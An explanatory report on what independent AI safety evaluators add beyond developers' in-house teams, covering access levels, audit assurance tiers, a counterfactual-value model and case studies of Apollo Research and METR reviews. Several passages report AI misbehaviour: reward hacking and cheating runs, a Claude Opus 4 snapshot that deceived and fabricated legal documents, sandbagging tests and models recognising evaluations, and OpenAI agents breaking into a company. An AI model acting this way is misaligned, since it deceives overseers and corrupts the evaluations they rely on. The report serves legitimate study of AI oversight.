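# What independent AI safety evaluators add to developers' in-house safety teams

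## Who tests frontier AI models for danger?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for abilities and behaviors that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or deceiving the people who run them. Developers' own employees, known as in-house teams, do most of this work. Independent evaluators do a smaller share. These are outside organizations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims and reach their own conclusions.

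Developers have few obligations to let outsiders test their models. No law requires it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published after a White House meeting in September 2026 where executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The European Union's AI Act only recommends outside testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act must seek independent evaluation, at least when they can find a qualified evaluator.

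### From task to release decision

A safety evaluation turns a worry about a model into tasks that evaluators can score. In biology, for example, a set of questions called ProtocolQA tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols, which is help a novice would otherwise need from an expert. Evaluators compare the model's score with that of human experts. METR (2025), an American non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat the experts on three of four biology evaluations and fell short only on ProtocolQA. That put o3 close to the level of danger that OpenAI labels "High", so a later model's ProtocolQA score could decide whether that model reached it.

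The developer then decides what to do, often after several rounds of testing and fixing. If a model looks very capable in biology or hacking, the developer can make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If the model lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer can disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. The developer usually publishes the test results in a system card, a document that describes the tests run on a model.

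A low score alone proves little, because the evaluator may not have got the best out of the model. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its notes and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget, so such scores show only the minimum a model can do.

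Scores can also come out too high. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning it could complete, at a set success rate, tasks that take a skilled person that long. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

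### Four kinds of tester

In-house teams start testing first and have the most access. The developer pays them, they work inside its systems, and they report to the managers who decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group receives safety evidence, including outside recommendations. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest, since the same company is pursuing capability, speed and market position, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early.

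The non-profit evaluators are small. METR had between 21 and 50 staff at the end of 2025, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. SecureBio tests for biological risk, and Transluce specialises in methods for looking inside a model. Philanthropy pays for much of this work, but AI companies also pay for some. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some turn it down. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

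Non-profit evaluators in principle report to the public, but the developer often reads the text first. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, it noted at the top that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. The terms vary. Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* received a draft of the public version a week ahead to give them notice, but METR did not seek their approval.

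Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute is by far the largest outside tester, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, sometimes with access to the model's reasoning or to internal documents. They answer to their governments, and the public sees only part of what they find, though the British institute publishes more than most.

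Commercial firms make up the rest. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking ability, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break the safeguards around models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed Pattern Labs as an outside tester alongside METR, Apollo Research and the two government institutes. The client pays the firm, and their contract determines what the firm may see. The client also receives the report and decides whether the firm may publish it. A firm that builds or runs tests to a client's order is a contractor, and the client may be a developer or an independent evaluator.

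Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people, including those in government, probably work full-time on testing frontier AI models outside the companies that develop them. They based their figures on public information and call them approximate.

### How much a tester gets to see

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, and most outside evaluators never get more access than that. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. METR needed only black-box access to evaluate models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025.

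Evaluators who test an early version through the developer's interface see the same things they would once the model is public, but early enough that a bad result could still change the release. Brundage and colleagues found that such access had rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

A commercial model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain a lot of information about them. To measure that knowledge, an evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer everything. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biology and cybersecurity testers models both with and without safeguards. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also had a panel of specialists try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would have helped a novice. Such versions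 carry their own risk. After incidents in outside cyber evaluations of its models in 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access.

Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and METR and Apollo Research have been able to read these in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5. This access matters most when evaluators suspect that a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, by telling it, in effect, that high scores might lead its developers to remove knowledge from it or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52 percent of those runs and in none of the comparison runs. If Apollo had seen only the answers, the result would have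 looked more reassuring than it was.

White-box access is permission to inspect or alter a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values computed as it runs). An evaluator with this access can retrain the model or look for knowledge that does not appear in its outputs. Anyone can do this with models whose weights are published. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outsiders rarely, if ever, got such access to the leading American developers' closed models.

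Internal documents and staff come last in the order, but an outsider can read a company's confidential papers without having access to the model's weights. METR has done roughly this. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted risk report, the developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose. METR (2026) then received the unredacted report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Access to staff has been rarer, and at the start of 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic announced in September 2026, from the consulting firm Accenture, are to have access like an employee's.

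### The 2023 pilots

Outside testing before release began on a small scale. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but no way to fine-tune them (train them further for a task). The team never saw the released version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. Limits in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI conceded in the GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgment would require testers to fine-tune and test the final model.

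People began to describe METR as an auditor. METR eventually explained that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. The work had been an informal pilot, or a research collaboration, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed to let the results influence a release. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

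METR lists its risk assessments in *Featured Research*, where the next entry after those pilots, GPT-4o, came nearly seventeen months later. By September 2026 the list had 22 entries, all but three of them done in partnership with a developer. Every entry up to the summer of 2025 concerns the capabilities of particular models. From that October METR also reviewed developers' methods and arguments, and its more recent publications include an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

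### Tests, reviews and audits

An outsider can assess whether a developer's own tests were sound by doing a methodology review, which checks how the developer ran its evaluation instead of repeating it. Testing the model alone doesn't answer that question.

METR's work on gpt-oss-120b is the best-documented case. OpenAI planned to publish this model's weights in 2025, which would let anyone retrain it for harm. Its researchers therefore retrained a copy as an attacker would, to see how dangerous it could become. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated the experiment. OpenAI instead showed METR and other reviewers a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on an older model. It required their suggestions to bear on catastrophic risk, to concern elicitation or further evaluations, and to be feasible within 14 business days. METR's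 review did not cover whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table shows eight, including five of the urgent ones. In the sixth urgent recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore improve the measurement but could not check the thresholds OpenAI would use to interpret it.

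Outsiders who review a whole risk report judge the argument as well as the method. In May, for example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the company as well as its models, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading about the company as a whole. The auditor may have tested the best-behaved model while the company runs a riskier one internally. The company may change a filter a week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may fail to do so once software connects it to other tools. Strong safeguards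 on a product also don't show how well the company protects the model's weights.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much trust an audit deserves. It stresses that its cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment soon.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What can still slip through | Estimated cost | Feasible (as judged in January 2026) |
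|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, its reasoning, some internal papers | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff across departments | Trouble in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
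| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

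Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three METR employees and two from Apollo Research are among the paper's co-authors, so evaluators are partly judging their own field. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value, and that such work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

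## What would count as added value, and which side should be better at what?

An outside evaluation adds value only if something turns out differently because of it. This difference is called its counterfactual impact. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives novices dangerous help in the laboratory, but the developer's staff had already noticed and were training the model to refuse. The report may be accurate, but the model would have been just as safe without it.

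For any one kind of problem, several things have to go right before an outsider changes the outcome. The problem has to exist, and the in-house team has to miss it or leave it unfixed. The outsider then has to find it, and someone with the power to act has to do so. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the outsider makes a difference. The value also depends on how much harm the fix prevents and on costs such as staff time, delayed releases and the risk of leaks:

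*Added value = chance the problem exists × chance the in-house team misses it or leaves it unfixed × chance the outsider finds it, given that × chance someone then acts × harm avoided − costs*

### An invented example

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a certain problem. The in-house team finds and fixes 80 of them. An outside evaluator finds 12 of the 20 that the team missed, and the developer acts on half of those. Six of the 1,000 models, or 0.6 percent, are safer because of the outside evaluator.

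An outside evaluator that uses the same methods as the in-house team will tend to miss the same things. If it finds only 20 percent of what the team missed, that makes four findings and two repaired models, and the gain drops to 0.2 percent.

An evaluator's overall success rate can hide this effect. If an in-house team catches 80 of 100 problems, a skilled evaluator who copies the developer's methods might catch 76 of those 80 and four of the 20 the team missed. A less skilled evaluator with unrelated methods might catch 60 percent of each group, or 48 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. The skilled evaluator catches more problems overall, 80 compared with 60. But the less skilled one finds three times as many problems that the developer didn't know about, so independence can matter as much as skill.

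The in-house team may also find a problem and not fix it, perhaps because a repair would delay the launch. If it leaves a quarter of its 80 findings unfixed, another 20 models are released with the problem. An outsider who finds 60 percent of these and gets action on half improves six more models, which adds another 0.6 percent. For this, the outsider needs the freedom to tell someone who will press for a repair, but not new methods. The assumption that half the findings lead to action is weaker here, because the developer has already decided to leave the problem alone.

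These figures all cover one kind of problem, so an evaluator who looks for ten unrelated kinds adds ten such gains together. The severity of the harm avoided can matter more than everything else in the calculation. A 0.2 percent chance of preventing a pandemic would justify great expense, even though a much larger chance of preventing some rude replies would not.

### Shared blind spots

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) argues for external auditors partly because several independent audits make a failure less likely, and they work better the more their methods differ. In practice, external evaluators and in-house teams have a good deal in common.

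Anthropic concluded, with only moderate confidence, that its model Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous. METR made its own risk judgements in its Frontier Risk Report. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, says both rely on "reliability claims", which are claims that the available tests would have exposed a hidden danger if there had been one. Redwood argues that neither capability tests nor auditing games, in which testers hunt for a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model, strongly support such claims. If Redwood is right, METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same mistake could have misled both.

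Shared tools create a similar risk. Apollo Research adopted Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, in November 2024. Sharing software saves work and makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it could mislead everyone who uses it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can do rigorous external evaluation, which limits both the diversity and the independence of oversight.

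Help from the developer can make an outside evaluator better at testing but less independent. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asked for regular technical discussions with the company staff who know a model best. It wanted their advice on elicitation and their internal results, so that it could calibrate its own results. An evaluator with this help will probably find more, but it may also end up looking where the company has already looked.

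How much overlap matters depends on what the developer wants from the outside evaluator. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. They can rerun a test with the same prompts and scoring, which exposes coding errors and flukes. A rerun won't reveal that the test measures the wrong thing, such as a biology quiz that tests general knowledge of microbes instead of the ability to make a weapon. A methodology review can catch this mistake, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it can't catch faults that appear only when the test runs. Outsiders can also review the whole safety argument, but they then depend on documents that may not match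 how the safeguards work in practice.

When the aim is robustness, outside evaluators use their own methods or attack a model's safeguards as a criminal would, which gives them the best chance of finding what the in-house team missed. The Forum cautions that outside methods vary in quality, and that few people have both skill in elicitation and deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity.

Supplementation means that outside experts help the developer build its own tests or share the work during a busy period. In the invented example, this would raise the in-house team's success rate above 80 percent instead of adding a second check. It can prevent as much harm as a second check, but the developer might have got the same benefit by hiring, and the developer keeps control of the results.

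Independent checks can also come from inside a company. Anthropic had both its Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR review its summer 2025 sabotage risk report, and Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews. When a company has such a team, a fair comparison sets an outside evaluator's findings against everything the company would have caught by itself, including through its internal critics.

### Where outsiders should have the edge

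In-house testers face social as well as commercial pressure. Apollo Research warned in 2023 that even at a well-meaning company, testers might be lenient because they don't want colleagues to think they are slowing things down. Outside evaluators have no product to release, though some depend on developers for money or access.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that the staff who train a model have no commercial reason to look for well-hidden scheming, in which the model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such a model may still perform perfectly well as a product. Apollo's impression is that these staff already work in a rush with few resources. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it plans to offer such assessments itself, but the incentive problem it describes would exist even if everyone at the developer were careful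 and honest.

Outsiders can also choose their own questions. In-house teams usually test for the dangers listed in their company's safety framework, so an evaluator who starts from a different list can find a problem that nobody inside the company had written a test for. UK AISI considers the freedom to choose which risks to test part of what makes independent evaluation legitimate. It looks for the risks with the greatest potential for harm and favours subjects where government has special knowledge.

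Some specialist knowledge is hard for a company to acquire. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says that private staff can obtain security clearances, but that large-scale work with classified material is difficult outside government, and impossible for the most sensitive material. It also cautions against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Testers can learn a lot about biological risk without a clearance, by measuring how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues that the pool of potential evaluators outside the companies is much larger than the one inside and covers more perspectives.

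An in-house team normally sees only its own company's models, partly because of competition and antitrust concerns. An evaluator that works with several developers can carry lessons from one to another and notice when one has a weaker safety culture. It can also spread the cost of developing a difficult test across them. Apollo says this last benefit will come only if outside assessments become normal practice, since one cooperative developer isn't enough.

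Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, argues that comparing companies helps pressure them to behave better, but can also give a developer more to lose by sharing private information. He classifies METR's Frontier Risk Report as deliberately hard to use for such comparisons. An evaluator may have to limit its comparisons to get useful information from developers.

Independent evaluators also add credibility. A developer might be right that no version of its model tried to game its training, but it can't publish the confidential records that would prove it. An evaluator can read those records and publish only a conclusion. People who distrust the developer have more reason to believe that conclusion, even when the evaluator found nothing wrong. The formula leaves this benefit out because it counts only problems that someone fixes.

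### Where in-house teams should have the edge

Apollo Research is enthusiastic about outside assessment but concedes that developers have much more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than outsiders could realistically acquire. It doubts that outsiders should promote their work as help with debugging. If reward hacking becomes bad enough to hold back a model's training, for instance, the developer already has a strong incentive to find the cause and is better equipped to do so. Apollo thinks external evaluators are needed for problems that developers have less incentive to investigate.

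By the logic of comparative advantage, an outside evaluator could be worse than the in-house team at every kind of test and still add value, as long as it works in areas where the team spends little effort. It would add much less by repeating the tests the company does best.

In-house teams also have more time. UK AISI sorted its tests into tiers by effort:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
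- A standard round, with some manual work and new attack strategies, takes one to two weeks.
- The most intensive tests, which include full attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour and sometimes experiments with human subjects, can take several weeks.

Outside evaluators have rarely had access to a model more than a few weeks before launch, which is barely enough time for the most intensive work. The institute saves time by designing its tests, and even drafting its reports, before it gets the model. An in-house team can begin during training and test many versions of the model.

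Sometimes only earlier versions of a model contain evidence of a problem. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. If so, an outside evaluator who saw only the final version could not have prevented it.

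Developers also have the advantage in elicitation. The British institute asked them for fine-tuning access and helpful-only models, and acknowledged that it was still a long way from being able to claim that its tests drew out anything close to a model's full capabilities. Even a government tester with a large staff therefore depends on the developer for some of the skill its tests require.

Finally, only the developer can fix the model. Apollo admitted in 2023 that auditors could say a model was unsafe to deploy but often couldn't explain how to make it safe. Auditors' recommendations also weren't binding. In arguing for auditing, Apollo assumed that regulators would eventually require outside audits and make companies act on worrying results.

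*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* disputes that assumption, arguing that no such regulation exists and that evaluations depend entirely on it. The first claim is now partly out of date. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the measure. This still falls well short of requiring a company to act when a test finds something dangerous. But the essay overstates how much evaluations depend on the law. Companies may be unlikely to act without a legal requirement, but OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss with no law compelling it to.

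Shlegeris distinguishes producing facts about a model from analysing evidence. Given the developers' advantages, he suspects that third parties will produce only a small part of the facts that matter in the most dangerous period, and that the company will supply the rest. If so, outsiders might add more by checking the company's reasoning than by running a few more tests, but they would also be more exposed to the company's errors and omissions.

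### Dividing the work

Neither side is better at everything, so the choice should depend on the test. Thurnherr and colleagues offer nine criteria for deciding who should develop an evaluation. Who should run it is a somewhat different question, but they acknowledge that the two overlap, because evaluators often have to know how a test was built to interpret the result.

Some criteria concern the risk, such as the expertise a test demands, whether it requires secret information, how urgently people need it, and how closely the test developer's incentives match the public interest in preventing the harm. Others concern the method, including how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily someone else can verify it.

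The paper then sorts candidates in two steps. The first step is to identify who can develop the test. The second is to determine which of them would be quickest or most efficient, and which are independent enough given the stakes. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, another consideration is whether a public body could detect a faulty test and how long that would take.

One of its examples is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues would have government institutes develop this test themselves, because the testers would need extensive access to the model and perhaps classified information, and the possible harm is enormous. Another test would measure how much a model helps people with biological weapons work by gathering public information. This test requires biologists but little access to the model and no classified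 information, so Thurnherr and colleagues would have governments fund several third parties, and possibly oblige AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that require only black-box access.

If an outsider can easily confirm that a company's test works, the company can use its skills to build the test despite its conflict of interest, and the outsider can spend its time elsewhere. When serious harm could come soon and no established test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the job to whoever can do it fastest, even if they are not independent. Their criteria have no weights, however, and they admit that many depend on questions that researchers have barely studied, including how large the various risks are. Two people could apply the criteria carefully and disagree about the result.

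### Deterrence and complacency

The invented example assumed that the in-house team would do the same work with or without an outsider. In 2023, Apollo Research gave reasons why outside audits might improve or weaken a company's own safety work. A company that knows an audit is coming, and that failure will lose it money or damage its reputation, may be more careful about how it trains and releases models. Or it may do less safety work because it expects auditors to catch its mistakes, and use them as a legal shield after an accident.

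Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models have the problem. The in-house team fixes everything it finds, the outsider finds 60 percent of what the team missed, and half of the outsider's findings lead to a repair.

| Situation | Fixed by the in-house team | Found by the outsider | Fixed after the outsider's finding | Total fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No outsider | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Outsider, no change in-house | 80 | 12 | 6 | 86 |
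| Outsider, more careful in-house testing | 90 | 6 | 3 | 93 |
| Outsider, less careful in-house testing | 70 | 18 | 9 | 79 |

Counting an evaluator's findings can understate or overstate its benefit. If the in-house team becomes more careful, the evaluator finds half as many problems, but the total benefit rises from six extra repairs to 13. If the team becomes complacent, the evaluator finds 50% more problems, but the models end up slightly less safe than they would have been without the evaluator.

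The claim that outside reviews deter violations rests mostly on argument. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that they would make companies follow their own safety rules more closely. Senior managers, board members and staff in other departments would also learn whether colleagues are keeping to the rules, which they may not otherwise know. Both effects are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure them.

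*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to show how deterrence could undermine itself. In its model, AI companies behave safely while a capable regulator is active. If the regulator earns a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, it soon has nobody to catch and no reason to pay for good detection. It then cuts spending on detection, companies return to unsafe behaviour, and the regulator's continued presence gives a false impression of safety. Evaluators aren't regulators, but a funder who rewarded them only for finding problems could create the same incentive.

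The closest formal argument about complacency comes from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models companies that contribute in turn to an AI product and share the revenue. In this model, a weak minimum safety standard can leave the product less safe than no standard. The paper proves that this can't happen if the minimum for the company that adapts the underlying AI is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached without regulation. The result concerns legal standards, so it is only an analogy for outside testing, but it gives a reason to worry about weak checks in particular.

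In the invented example, an outsider who finds 60 percent of what the in-house team missed would still leave a small net gain if the team's own success rate fell from 80 to 72 percent. If the outsider shared the team's methods and found only 20 percent, a fall to 77 percent would be enough to eliminate the benefit. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments should complement internal safety work without replacing it. Checking whether developers follow this would require comparing how much testing they did themselves before and after the outsiders came.

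## What have outside evaluators found, and did developers act on it?

Outside evaluators have found faults in frontier models and in developers' tests and written arguments about risk. Developers have usually responded by correcting a document, improving a test or strengthening a safeguard. But the best-documented decisions to delay or cancel a release followed developers' own findings.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4

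In 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, saved before training was complete, to test for scheming. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, either publicly or inside the company, because it deceived people so often when deception would help it reach a goal. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, though Apollo thought the model's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice.

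Anthropic released a later version instead. It said Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in this and other snapshots from a similar stage of training. It attributed the behaviour to a broader fault in the model, which too readily followed harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a customer gives a model). In its tests, Apollo had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. Anthropic worked on the fault, reran Apollo's most worrying examples on the final model and reported much better behaviour. It did not ask Apollo to formally assess the final model.

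If that account is right, Apollo made little difference, because the in-house team already knew about the problem and would have fixed it anyway. But Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and readers have only its word for what its staff knew before Apollo reported. Apollo still gave Anthropic specific examples to retest, and it gave the public a blunter warning than a company might have written about its own model.

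### A better test for gpt-oss

Outside reviewers had a clearer effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI adopted about half of METR's 17 recommendations, declined the rest, and says the reviewers' feedback changed its final retraining process.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes some of the changes. OpenAI ran more retraining experiments on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, added a troubleshooting test that the model could not have seen in training, and replaced an outdated virology test. It rejected a suggestion to leave out its ProtocolQA results and continued to compare gpt-oss with closed models as well as open ones.

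OpenAI concluded that the retrained model fell short of its "High" danger level even with the improved test, and published the weights in August 2025. A better test could have changed that outcome only if the model had scored higher on it.

### METR's objections to the case for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The report considered eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, from deliberately doing poor safety research to distorting decisions in governments. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, read a draft review by Anthropic's internal critics and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

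METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence could not have existed before the release.

METR found no "critical" issues, meaning ones that would probably affect the report's main conclusion. Its final review contains six "significant" issues, each of which creates meaningful uncertainty about a particular claim, and nine minor ones.

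Three of METR's significant objections concern Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR was uncertain about this claim, although it agreed with the report's other three central claims. The assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR thought it might also have missed something worse. METR also objected that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without investigating in depth how often the model recognised them as tests, or how that affected its behaviour. Its third objection was that the evidence as a whole did not strongly support the claim.

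While testing what Opus 4.6 could do, METR found 19 runs in which the model had cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its software and its checks for cheating between the two models. METR also drew on examples from outside researchers and from Anthropic's own system card, so Anthropic's in-house team already knew about some of them.

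METR had three other significant objections. First, Anthropic had not run tests that directly measured how well the model could reason without revealing its thinking and that were thorough enough to draw out its full ability. Second, the arguments about three of the eight dangers relied on the same alignment assessment that METR considered too insensitive. Third, METR wanted Anthropic to state explicitly that the conclusion held only if no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards.

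The nine minor objections were:

- Opus 4.6 might differ too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be strongly reassuring.
- The misbehaviour in tests was hard to square with the claim that training gave the model no significant incentive to develop dangerous goals.
- It was also in tension with the claim that efforts to give the model an honest character had largely worked.
- An automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4 percent of them, and its instructions needed rewording.
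- Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion.
- Further training might raise the model's score on a test of completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed.
- Anthropic assumed that mathematics was among the subjects where hidden reasoning would help most, which METR thought unlikely.
- The report somewhat overstated the results of a staff survey.
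- A problem that spread between copies of the model might also affect the AI systems monitoring them.

Anthropic told METR privately that the side-task test had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less concerned about the model, but also slightly more inclined to suspect errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised the report after receiving a draft of METR's review, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections. The model was already on sale when Anthropic made these revisions. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic's argument focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and neglected other stages of training. METR also recommended practical changes, such as extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 percent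 to nearly full coverage.

### A survey answer that nobody gave

The staff survey mattered more in METR's next review, which covered the risk that AI could automate scientific research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

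In March, METR wrote that all five changed their answers after this follow-up, and it worried that the contact might have pressured them. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly said no. In fact, 15 people thought the chance was below 50 percent and one had not directly answered the question. Anthropic's staff had this information, but the published report was wrong.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and restore the word "modest", which the report had omitted when describing the software improvements. On that basis, METR dropped one significant and one minor objection, leaving seven.

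Even with the correct count, the survey was weak evidence. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50 percent", so a unanimous answer could have meant any risk from almost zero to almost 50 percent. METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. METR rated both problems as significant.

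METR raised two more significant objections to the wider argument. The first was that Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, such as biology, without justifying this. The second was that Anthropic looked only at whether AI could fully automate research. METR argued that progress could speed up dramatically even if people still chose the direction of the research and AI did the rest.

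Its three minor objections were about the small number of respondents, the possible effect of the follow-up, and the wording of the survey. The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations supported this, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

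### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's warning about partial automation soon became relevant. Between August and October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration, mainly by helping human researchers rather than by working alone.

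The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent ordinary research.

Anthropic already knew much of this. Its system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's equivalent figure was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that it was higher because METR included unreleased models. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

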